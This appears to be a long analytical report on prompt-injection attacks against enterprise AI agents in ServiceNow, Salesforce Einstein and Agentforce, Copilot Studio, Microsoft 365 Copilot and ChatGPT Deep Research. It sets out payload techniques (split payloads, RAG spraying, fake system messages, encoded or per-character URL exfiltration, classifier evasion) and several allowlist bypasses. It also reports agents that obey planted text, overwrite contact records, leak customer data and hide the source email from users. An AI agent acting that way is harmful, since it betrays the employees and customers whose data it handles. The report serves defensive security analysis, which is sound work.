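Costello demonstrated the attack to ServiceNow's security team and sent it a draft of his post. The team replied that the system was working as designed. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow then updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of agents communicating with each other, crediting Costello. In early 2026 the feature was still on by default.

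Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix would be to put a person in the loop, which he admitted would undercut the automation. He wants the feature to be opt-in so that each company can choose whether to use it. ServiceNow has a good reason to offer it, since agents that each do one job well can combine to handle larger tasks, but that is a weaker reason to turn it on for customers who don't know it exists. An opt-in setting would protect companies that never needed the feature, though not those that enabled it carelessly, and companies that want it would have to make one extra decision. ServiceNow has since taken a similar approach to who may invoke agents. Newly activated systems now deny access unless an administrator grants it, while customers who upgrade have to opt in to the stricter rule.

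AppOmni announced a product that monitors ServiceNow agents in the same month as the finding, so it profits from customers' concern. However, most of its advice uses settings that customers already have. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not an incident. It also found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, so AppOmni's account has no independent check.

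### Support cases that change customer records

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers and support requests (which Salesforce calls "cases"). Its assistant, Einstein, can search these records, and administrators can add actions that let it change them. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a demonstration in which planted cases made Einstein overwrite customers' contact details. Here, too, an employee was present and asked Einstein two ordinary questions.

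Outsiders can create cases through a public web form or by emailing a support address, often without logging in. Salesforce had designed Einstein so that its model would not read these cases. The model chose a search tool, and ordinary code then put the results on the employee's screen. But the results stayed in the conversation, so the model read them when the employee asked a follow-up question. Zenity first tested this with a case that told Einstein the user's name was Tom. After listing the open cases, Einstein gave that name when asked for the user's name.

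The subject line was the only free text a search passed on from each case, and it can hold only 255 characters, so Zenity spread its payload over four cases. The combined text said that under a new company policy, Einstein should treat a question about the first case as an order to look up every contact and replace its details with an attacker's address. An employee would trigger the attack by asking for the open cases and then asking what the first one was about. Einstein showed only the first three results on screen, so planted cases further down the list could reach the model without the employee seeing them.

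The attack requires an action called Update Customer Contact, which Einstein doesn't have until an administrator adds it. Zenity Labs says adding it takes two clicks and thinks companies are likely to add such actions. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about the demonstration, the researchers say they found hundreds of public case forms by searching Google. They don't say how many of the companies with those forms had added the action.

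With the addresses changed, the company would send its customers' mail to the attacker, whose server could read each message and forward it. Blocking Einstein's web requests or checking its replies would not have stopped this, because Einstein itself never had to send any data out. Even if the attacker ignored the mail, the company would no longer have had working contact details. To prevent this kind of damage, a company has to restrict what an agent may change as well as what it may send.

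Limiting how often an agent can repeat an action would help against changes on this scale. ServiceNow says its agents can, by default, use the same tool no more than seven times in a row. But an attacker who wants one particular customer's mail only has to change one address, and that change could go unnoticed for a long time among thousands of correct records.

Zenity and Salesforce disagree about whether the flaw still exists. Zenity Labs wrote that Salesforce would give no date for a fix and that the attack still worked. Salesforce told SecurityWeek (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*) that it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025 and that nobody could exploit it any longer. Its statement to Morgan (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*) was more cautious, describing controls "designed to mitigate prompt injection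 risks". Salesforce may well have blocked Zenity's particular attack without blocking variations on it.

Einstein's original protection would do little to protect an unattended agent. An assistant that looks up cases for an employee can display them without reading them, but an agent has to read a case to summarise it or classify it by its description. The attacker also wouldn't have to predict an employee's question, because the payload could take effect as soon as the agent read it. Zenity has attacked an agent that handles a company's emails without an employee (see the section on emails).

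### A benchmark of customer-service agents

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measured how often customers could persuade a company's AI agent to do something the company forbids, such as waiving a fee or disclosing another person's records. The benchmark has 100 attack messages across ten kinds of business, including an airline, a bank and a hotel. Zhang gave each message to five models, told each model to act as the business's agent, and recorded its first reply. The models had no tools and could not retrieve anything.

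Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 to 5. Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success for the attacker. These successes include replies in which the agent agreed to the request but said it lacked the access to carry it out, which earn a 4.

| Technique | What the message does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into harmless-looking parts for the model to join | 26.2% |
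| Adversarial suffix | Adds pressure, meaningless text or a link | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims authority or gives the agent a new role | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Encodes or disguises the request | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the agent to disregard its rules | 10.2% |

These rates come from a regression that adjusts for the business, the model and the judge. The adjusted rates were 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The margins of error are wide with 100 messages, and DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval runs from 20.9% to 31.7%.

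The two judges rank the techniques similarly. Their rankings correlate at 0.90 in the unadjusted rates, which are better evidence than the adjusted results that Zhang finds reassuring. The adjusted rankings had to match because the regression assumes that a judge's strictness affects every technique alike. The figure for obfuscation is the least certain, because Claude sometimes refused to score encoded messages. Zhang says in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand and in another that the main analysis left them out.

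Attacks on the airline's agent succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for the healthcare portal, the housing service and the second-hand marketplace. Each business had its own messages and instructions, so this difference doesn't show that airlines are unusually exposed. For example, the airline's agent, unlike the online shop's, had no orders against carrying out encoded or assembled instructions.

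The benchmark's rates could overstate or understate how often attacks through stored tickets succeed. In the benchmark, the attacker is the agent's user, whom the model is trained to help, while the sender of a ticket is a third party. If models distinguished between the two, attacks through tickets should succeed less often, but the findings of Ye and colleagues and OpenAI's own tests give reason to doubt that models do. The benchmark also can't measure what happens after an agent agrees to a request. An agent with tools might send the record it promised, or a permission check might stop it.

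The payload splitting result parallels the Einstein attack, though Zhang put all the parts in one message and Zenity put them in separate cases. A filter that scans a whole message at least receives every part of Zhang's attack, while one that checks each case separately would never process Zenity's complete payload at once.

The benchmark applies most directly to an unattended agent that answers tickets and can grant refunds or waive charges. The sender talks to this agent much as Zhang's customers did, and granting the request immediately costs the company money, even if the agent never opens anyone else's records.

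## Web forms that write into customer and lead records

Companies also collect text from strangers through enquiry forms on their websites. The answers usually go into a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customers and prospects. Each enquiry becomes a lead, a record of a potential customer. Two published attacks, Noma Labs' ForcedLeak (2025) and Capsule Security's PipeLeak (2026), begin with a lead form and target Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. A third, Capsule's ShareLeak (2026), begins with a form in Microsoft's SharePoint. Noma and Capsule sell security for AI agents, and they staged all three attacks themselves.

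### How a stranger's text becomes a company record

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead forms copy what a visitor types straight into the CRM. Companies often use them at conferences and trade shows and in marketing campaigns, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site.

Suppose the freezer manufacturer has such a form, and a laboratory manager enters her name, her employer and, under "Description", what she needs. Salesforce saves this as a lead, alongside leads that the company's own salespeople typed in. An agent that looks it up gets a record from the company's own database, in which the Description field has the same label whoever wrote it. The record may also note that the lead came from the website, but that only helps if the agent fetches the note and takes it into account. Once a salesperson adds a remark, the record contains text from both an employee and a stranger.

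In the Cato and Supabase attacks, the data got out through the reply to a support ticket, which the person who filed the ticket can usually reopen and read. A sales form normally shows only a thank-you page after it is submitted, so an attacker who uses one needs another way to get the data out. ForcedLeak used an image, while PipeLeak and ShareLeak used email.

The attacker can't choose when the payload runs unless the company has an agent that processes each form on arrival. But as BeyondMachines points out, a planted lead can lie dormant in the CRM until an employee's routine question brings it up. By then, nobody may remember where it came from.

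### ForcedLeak

Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, published the ForcedLeak attack on 25 September 2025. It affected companies that used Salesforce's Agentforce and had Web-to-Lead switched on. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The first rating was 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

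Noma put its payload in the Description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters, far more than Zenity had in its attack on Einstein. The payload, which Willison (2025) reprints in *ForcedLeak*, is only a few hundred characters long, so a much shorter field would also have held it.

The payload had four numbered items, none of which was an instruction to disregard the agent's rules. The first two were questions about how many leads the company had and what colour red and yellow make. The third was a request for the leads' email addresses. The fourth was an instruction to end the answer with a preview image whose web address contained those email addresses.

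An employee then gave Agentforce what The Hacker News (2025) calls a standard query for processing incoming leads. The agent fetched the record and followed the instructions in the payload as well as the employee's. The colour question tested whether the agent would keep to its job, and Dataconomy says the agent answered it even though it had nothing to do with sales. Varonis, which sells data security, calls this "a failure of scope", because the whole description entered the agent's context and Agentforce had no strict boundaries within it.

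However, restricting the agent to sales topics would not have prevented the theft. A filter for off-topic requests would have caught the colour question, but looking up leads' email addresses is ordinary work for a sales agent. The employee was presumably entitled to see those addresses, so the agent was a confused deputy, like Dana's assistant.

The agent's answer then appeared in the employee's browser, which tried to load the image. The request sent the leads' email addresses to the server that hosted the image, and the employee did not have to click anything.

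To guard against this trick, Salesforce sent browsers a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images and other material. But the list still included an expired domain with a Salesforce-like name. Noma's researchers bought it for about $5, and the browser treated it as trusted.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to the timeline in Paganini's (2025) *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Willison says Salesforce first corrected the content security policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also re-secured the expired domain. On 8 September, it began enforcing a further restriction, Trusted URLs, which stops Agentforce and Einstein from generating or calling external web addresses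 that the customer's administrator has not approved.

These changes did not remove payloads that attackers might already have planted. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports Noma's advice that customers search their existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. A company that skips this search could keep a planted lead for years. The lead's original image request would fail, but an attacker could have included instructions for sending data out by other routes.

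### Allowlists of destinations and how they fail

An allowlist, or list of permitted destinations, has an advantage over scanning the incoming text because ordinary software can enforce it however the payload is worded and whether or not the model has followed it. An attacker can register a new domain in minutes, but it won't be on the list. The protection fails if an attacker can receive anything at a permitted destination, and researchers have found several ways to do that.

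In ForcedLeak, the domain was safe when Salesforce added it and became unsafe when its registration lapsed. Trusted URLs does not solve this problem, and customers now share it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service. A company that adds a small supplier's domain and forgets to remove it when the supplier closes has the same gap that Salesforce had.

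A list of permitted domains also fails to protect data when anyone can open an account on one of them, because the list doesn't distinguish the company's account from an attacker's. Willison describes two such cases from January 2026. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's API, which can store files. PromptArmor wrote a payload that contained the attacker's access key and told the agent to upload the user's files there, which put them in the attacker's account. In the other case, a malicious email made the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, submit the contents of dozens of sensitive emails to an attacker's Google Form.

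Some services on an allowlist will forward requests to sites that are not on it. In June 2026, Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began when a user clicked a link containing instructions. Copilot's policy blocked images from most websites but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The researchers had the browser send its request to Bing, which then fetched the attacker's address. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* calls this a server-side request forgery, a well-known type of web vulnerability in which an attacker gets a server to make requests for them.

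SearchLeak defeated a second protection through timing. Copilot was supposed to wrap its output in a marker that makes the browser display it as plain text. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that Copilot added the marker only after finishing its answer, but the browser began loading images from the unfinished text before then. Microsoft patched the flaw before Varonis published it, and by December 2026 had also closed three more routes that Cato found for getting data out of Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists these as an image address, a saved file link and code.

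An allowlist of web addresses does not stop an agent from sending data by means other than a web request, and PipeLeak exploited this gap.

### PipeLeak

Capsule Security published PipeLeak on 15 April 2026, about seven months after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs. Like ForcedLeak, it starts with a payload in a lead form that anyone can fill in without logging in. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), which drew on Capsule's disclosures before publication, reports that when an employee asked the Agentforce agent to review the lead, the agent followed the payload as if it were part of the task. It used one tool to retrieve lead records and another to email them to an outside address.

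The theft extended beyond one record. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his team "did not get to any limitation" on how much the agent would send (*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, 2026). The employee who had triggered the agent saw no sign that data had left the company.

Giving the agent a tool that returns only one record at a time wouldn't necessarily prevent bulk theft. Tenable, another security firm, built a test agent in Copilot Studio with dummy customer data and a tool for getting a single item from a list. When the testers asked for several reservations, the agent ran the tool once for each and returned customers' card details in one message. The testers typed to the agent directly, but a payload could contain the same request. A limit on the number of records per task would work better, provided the surrounding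 software enforces it.

PipeLeak showed that a stranger's form entry could still steer the agent even after the ForcedLeak fix. Capsule only needed a different way to get the data out. The two firms may have tested agents with different configurations, so comparing their results doesn't show how often either attack would work on a typical customer's system.

### ShareLeak

Capsule's other attack used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and SharePoint, its service for storing documents and lists. A company can build a SharePoint form whose entries become items in a list, and have an agent process each one.

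Capsule put its payload in the form's comments field and made it look like a system message. According to VentureBeat, Copilot Studio joined the form text to the agent's system instructions without removing anything first. The agent followed the payload's instructions, searched its connected SharePoint lists for customer data, and sent the data to the attacker through Outlook. CSO Online says the data included names, addresses and phone numbers.

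Companies usually guard against this with data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving the company. In Capsule's test the software did not react, because the agent sent the email through an Outlook action it was authorised to use.

Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2026-21520 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents, although Microsoft had previously listed EchoLeak, an email attack on its Copilot assistant. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the score reflects an attack that requires no privileges or user action and can do great harm to confidentiality, but none to the system's integrity or availability.

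Noma scored its own discovery, ForcedLeak, at 9.4, while Microsoft scored ShareLeak, a flaw in its own product, so the scores do not establish that ForcedLeak was much worse. ForcedLeak also needed an employee to ask a question, which made it harder to carry out in that respect. Microsoft separately rated ShareLeak "Critical", the highest grade on its own scale.

Nobody appears to have used ShareLeak against a real company. Microsoft lists it as not exploited, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also records no exploitation. But CISA classed the attack as automatable, so an attacker could have used a program to try it on many forms.

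### Whether data still left after Microsoft's patch

Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports any test of the system after Microsoft patched it. VentureBeat's article describes a test in which a safety check flagged the agent's request as suspicious but failed to stop the data from going out. The article's title suggests that the patch failed, and Claw Times, a small news site, took it that way, writing that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", but the article doesn't support this.

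The dates also suggest that the test took place before the patch. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and deployed the patch on 15 January 2026. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official CVE record, became public a week later. VentureBeat advises companies to look for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January, which would make little sense if the attack still worked in April. The flaw must have existed before Capsule found it, though, so a company would do better to check from the day its agent began reading forms.

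The flagged request is still troubling because the platform let the agent continue after a detector had recognised the attack. A company that sees a detector listed as a product feature should therefore ask whether a detection stops the action or is only logged.

### What each fix blocked

| Attack | How the data left | Vendor's response | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Image request to an expired domain on the allowlist | Salesforce corrected the list, re-secured the domain and enforced Trusted URLs | The same form with another route, such as email |
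| PipeLeak | Email sent by the agent | Salesforce says it remedied the scenario and requires confirmation for email actions by default | Actions that need no confirmation, or an email that the employee approves without reading |
| ShareLeak | Email sent by the agent through Outlook | Microsoft patched the service without publishing details | Unknown |

Microsoft made its change on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. That protects companies that would never have read an advisory, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge what the patch covers. The patch may separate form entries from system instructions, filter out text that imitates a system message, or restrict the email action, and these would offer very different levels of protection.

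INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes ShareLeak as command injection. In that type of flaw, according to stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), software builds a command from outside input and fails to neutralise special elements that could change it. This description fits ShareLeak's fake system message well, because the message has recognisable features that Microsoft could remove. It is a poor fit for ordinary polite requests, like the ones in ForcedLeak's payload, which have no special elements to remove. Microsoft could also put the form text in a separate part of the input, but that might not be enough, given what Ye and colleagues found about role tags.

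Microsoft may have patched ShareLeak the way it patched a different attack on Copilot Studio, which Zenity reported in 2025 and Microsoft fixed within two months. In a post on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Zenity said its tests indicated that the earlier fix was mainly a classifier that now recognised Zenity's payload. If the ShareLeak patch works the same way, a reworded payload might get through, though this is only a guess from one precedent.

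Salesforce also has a prompt injection detector. PromptArmor describes it as an optional beta setting and says that Salesforce appears to train AI on customer data when it is on, which gives companies worried about that data a reason to leave it off.

Closing an exfiltration route does not stop the injection, which happens earlier. Trusted URLs takes effect when the agent produces a web address, after the model has already read the lead and followed the payload. Even with every exfiltration route closed, a payload in a lead could still make the agent describe a worthless enquiry as urgent or, if the agent has a tool for it, change other records, as Zenity's planted cases did.

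Closing the routes through which data can leave still helps. Each closure removes the easiest version of the attack, and an attacker who can't collect any data has less reason to submit the form. Finding every route is hard because agents gain new ones whenever somebody adds a tool.

VentureBeat recommends that companies allow Copilot Studio agents to send email only to addresses within the organisation. This would have stopped ShareLeak as Capsule demonstrated it. But *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes another Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, which sent data to the attacker when the user opened the message, even though the email itself never left the company. Restricting recipients therefore works only if the email program also blocks images from unknown sites.

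### Configuration or platform

Capsule and Salesforce disagreed about who was responsible for PipeLeak. According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the exfiltration "configuration-specific". Customers could have required a person to confirm the agent's actions, which would have prevented it from sending the email on its own. Capsule replied that the platform's defaults were insecure and that an untrusted form entry should not be able to change an agent's goals.

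Salesforce had some grounds for its view. The agent could leak data only because somebody had given it access to many leads and a way to send email. Salesforce had also already begun to tighten confirmations. According to its *Security Advisories* page, on 14 August 2025 it began requiring confirmation for Update Customer Contact, the action Zenity had used to overwrite contact details, and for one similar action. Eleven days later it added eight more, including commenting on a case and resetting a password. It described this as a measure for all of Agentforce's standard actions, and recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

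None of the ten actions it named is a general tool for sending email, though. The press accounts don't make clear whether Capsule used an email action that Salesforce supplied or built its own. If Salesforce supplied it, Salesforce had left a dangerous default in place after recognising the risk. If Capsule built it, Salesforce could reasonably say that it had warned customers about exactly this. The accounts agree that the injected text came through a form that Salesforce's customers put on their websites for strangers to fill in, and connecting an agent to those leads is an intended use of the product.

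Capsule is right that the platform mixes data with instructions, but so does every product that passes outsiders' text to a language model. Salesforce can still control how much an agent may do by default after reading such text.

The two companies also disagree about whether confirmation is a reasonable remedy. Paz told VentureBeat that "if the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent". He has a commercial interest in this view, since Capsule sells software that checks an agent's tool calls automatically, and it announced $7 million in funding on the day it published the attacks. Stopping PipeLeak would also only require an employee to approve emails to outsiders, not every operation, and the agent could still look up and summarise leads by itself. Approving those emails would still be a lot of work for a company whose agent answers hundreds of enquiries a day.

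Salesforce moved towards Capsule's position soon after publication. VentureBeat had reported that Salesforce patched ForcedLeak's web route but not the email route, but Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies had patched. Claw Times, which credits VentureBeat, quotes Salesforce as having "remediated the specific scenario described" and reports that the company now requires confirmation by default for agents' email actions. As of July 2026, Salesforce's advisories page had no entry about PipeLeak, so customers who relied on it would not have learned of the attack or the new default.

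As with the ticket attacks, the new default helps only if the employee reads the email before approving it. A long list of other people's contact details would stand out, but one valuable customer's details in the middle of a normal reply would be much easier to miss.

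## Emails from vendors and customers

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in that employee's mailbox. An assistant reads the text when the employee asks a question that leads it to the message. Companies also publish shared addresses for support, sales and invoices, and an agent may read and answer whatever arrives there without an employee's involvement.

An attacker who emails an employee has to guess what the employee will ask the assistant, and sees nothing unless the attack works. If an agent handles the email instead, the attacker may get an answer within seconds, which can help in planning the next message.

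### EchoLeak: an email that waits for a question

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs found that an email from any outside address could make Copilot leak this material. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which Aim staged itself. Microsoft confirmed that the vulnerability had affected no customers.

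Microsoft used a classifier to stop prompt injections from reaching the model. Aim's researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if for the person receiving the email, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia says good examples for training such classifiers are scarce. Email makes the task harder because people email each other instructions all day, so a classifier that blocked all instructions would block much of a company's mail.

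Aim then had to get Copilot to fetch the email when the employee asked about something else. Retrieval systems often split long texts into chunks and fetch those closest in meaning to the question, so a short email about one topic would come up only for questions on that topic. Aim instead sent one very long email with many sections. Each had a heading on a common workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. A question about any of these subjects could bring up a chunk containing all the instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of adding fetched text to a model's input. He reports that it worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

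The payload contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its input into a web address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not those written in a less common style, with a label in the text and the address further down. Aim could therefore get a link into the answer, which the employee would have to click. An image would load without a click, as in ForcedLeak, but Copilot's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains.

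Aim searched those domains for a service that would forward a request. One in SharePoint did, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service required no invitation. The employee's browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, which contained the data, to the attacker's server. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing in much the same way.

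The payload also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, supposedly for compliance reasons. According to the academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

The attack could leak anything in Copilot's input, including the earlier conversation and the documents fetched for the current question, so the information exposed depended on what the employee asked. If the employee asked about parental leave, Copilot might fetch the payload along with HR documents of little value to the attacker. If the employee asked about a planned merger, Copilot would fetch more valuable documents but might not fetch the payload.

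Aim called EchoLeak "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question. Unlike Rovo's user in PromptArmor's test, the employee didn't have to give the assistant the poisoned text. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June.

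Ravia knows of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent the attack. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft has since reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Those options would keep an outsider's payload away from the model, but they would also stop Copilot from helping employees with a supplier's emails. Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, much as Supabase does with query results.

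### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a fix and a way around it

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data out. *ShadowLeak*, by the network security company Radware, describes an email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode in which the data never passed through the user's computer. Deep Research spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report and can connect to a user's Gmail account.

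In Radware's demonstration, the mailbox held an HR email containing an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker about a restructuring. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process. Because this request covered all of the day's mail, Radware didn't need a long email covering many topics for the agent to find it.

Deep Research refused a plain request to send the personal details to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented the request as the user's own. The researchers then learned the name of the tool that opens web pages by asking the agent about its tools and studying the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. When the email told the agent to use that tool and keep trying, the agent sometimes opened the attacker's address but left out the personal details. It included them reliably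 only after the email told it to encode them first, supposedly for security. Radware thinks this worked because the model encoded the details before the request reached the software that makes web requests, so that software received only a harmless-looking string.

Radware claims a 100% success rate in repeated tests, without saying how many it ran. OpenAI later published part of the email as an example and says the email worked 50% of the time with the same user request. Either rate would be high enough for an attacker. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware says that several variants worked and that it sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report.

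Because OpenAI's servers made the web request, the user's company could not have detected it with its own web filters or browser policies. Radware also found no limit on which addresses the agent could open. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August 2025. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the fix stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open an address from an email but not add data to it.

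Radware then found a way to send data without having ChatGPT alter a web address. The new email listed one address for each letter and digit, and told ChatGPT to spell out the stolen information by opening them in turn. To send the name Dana, ChatGPT would open the addresses for D, A, N and A, and the attacker would read the name in the server's log. To keep the characters in order, Radware supplied a separate set of addresses for each position. A 20-character string would need 720 addresses, 36 for each position, which an email can easily hold in hidden text.

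Radware reported this vulnerability on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

One version of ZombieAgent could also spread. The email had ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same payload to each address. In another version, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory, which carries over between chats. From then on, ChatGPT read the attacker's email and followed its instructions before answering any message. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector such as Gmail in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first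 and then a connector.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter rule. An agent may open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* connects a similar restriction on links in emails to Radware's finding, although OpenAI's post doesn't mention Radware.

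The rule would have stopped ShadowLeak, since no crawler would have recorded an address containing that employee's encoded details. It would also stop ZombieAgent unless the attacker first got the crawler to record the ready-made addresses, perhaps by listing them on a public page. OpenAI says the rule prevents leaks "through the URL itself", but ZombieAgent leaked data through the choice of addresses, each of which was harmless on its own. OpenAI may have other ways to detect such a sequence, though its post doesn't describe any.

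OpenAI has been trying to block this exfiltration route for years. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the company introduced its first check on web addresses in December 2023. The blog's author found several ways around the check and discovered that OpenAI had left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

### An agent that answers a shared mailbox

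In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent reads requests sent to a shared inbox, looks up the customer's previous engagements, and forwards each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity built and attacked a simplified replica, so its results don't show whether McKinsey's own agent was vulnerable.

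The replica started whenever an email arrived, as Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story*, explains. It had a file listing which representative handled each account, a tool for fetching customer records from Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. Zenity's attack took four steps:

1. An email claimed to correct a mistake in the agent's instructions. It told the agent to list its knowledge sources, the files it could consult, and send the list to the attacker. The agent did so.
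2. A similar email asked for the agent's tools. The reply named and described them, including a built-in search tool that Copilot Studio normally keeps in the background.
3. The next email asked for the contents of the account file by name. The agent sent the whole file, about ten rows. Zenity Labs estimates that it could have sent about 100 rows at a time.
4. The last email told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of customer records.

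Zenity describes this as stealing the "entire CRM", but it also says the agent sent as many records as would fit in one email. An attacker would need many emails to take a large company's records, so someone would be more likely to notice.

These emails addressed the agent openly and were much cruder than Aim's, but the attacker could learn from the replies. The agent gave the names of its files and tools, so the attacker didn't have to guess, unlike in the Supabase attack. Sending email was part of the agent's job, so the attacker didn't need an image or a forwarding service to get the data out.

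Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft fixed it on 24 April, rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The fix seemed to rely mainly on a classifier, a type of defence that EchoLeak had already got past. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* calls many security firms' reports overhyped, but treats this one as serious because Microsoft did. It says administrators probably wouldn't find such a theft in Copilot's logs, because they wouldn't know what to search for.

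*Pwn the Enterprise* says that Zenity used its own scanning tool to find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. It doesn't say how many of them read email or had access to customer records, so the number of agents an attacker could find isn't an estimate of how many companies would have lost data.

Zenity Labs advises companies to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. This would work well for an agent that deals with twenty regular suppliers. A customer service inbox has to accept messages from new customers, so a fixed list wouldn't work there.

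Microsoft (2026) proposes checking each of an AI agent's actions before it runs. It describes a hypothetical agent that reads every message sent to a company's invoice address, records the payment details and emails a confirmation to the sender. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's finance documents for sensitive information and email it back. Before the agent runs the search, Microsoft's Defender software receives the planned action, the search terms and details of the email that triggered it, and blocks the search.

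Microsoft gives no figures for how often Defender decides correctly. Searching for unrelated documents is also one of the easier attacks to catch, because processing an invoice doesn't require it. If the email instead contained an attacker's bank details, recording them would look like the agent's normal work.

### What sender authentication proves

Companies check the origin of incoming email with three standards. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" address, and specifies what the recipient's mail system should do if neither matches.

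A message can pass all three checks and still contain a payload. An attacker can register a domain and authenticate mail from it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of attacks on personal agents through email, adds that hostile text can also arrive in forwarded messages, on mailing lists, or from compromised accounts. If an attacker took over the mailbox of a bookkeeper at the freezer manufacturer's compressor supplier, the attacker's emails would come from the right server with a valid signature.

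Fraudsters already exploit supplier accounts without AI. IOFM's *Using AI for Email Risk Reviews*, advice for staff who manage vendors, warns that fraudsters send requests from a real vendor's account and continue an old email thread to look more convincing. Mashabane (2026), in *Phishing attacks shift from people to AI*, quotes security consultant Richard Frost on a case in which a customer and its supplier both lost money. The attacker used the customer's compromised mailbox to send a fake invoice for the balance of a transaction, while asking the supplier to refund the deposit.

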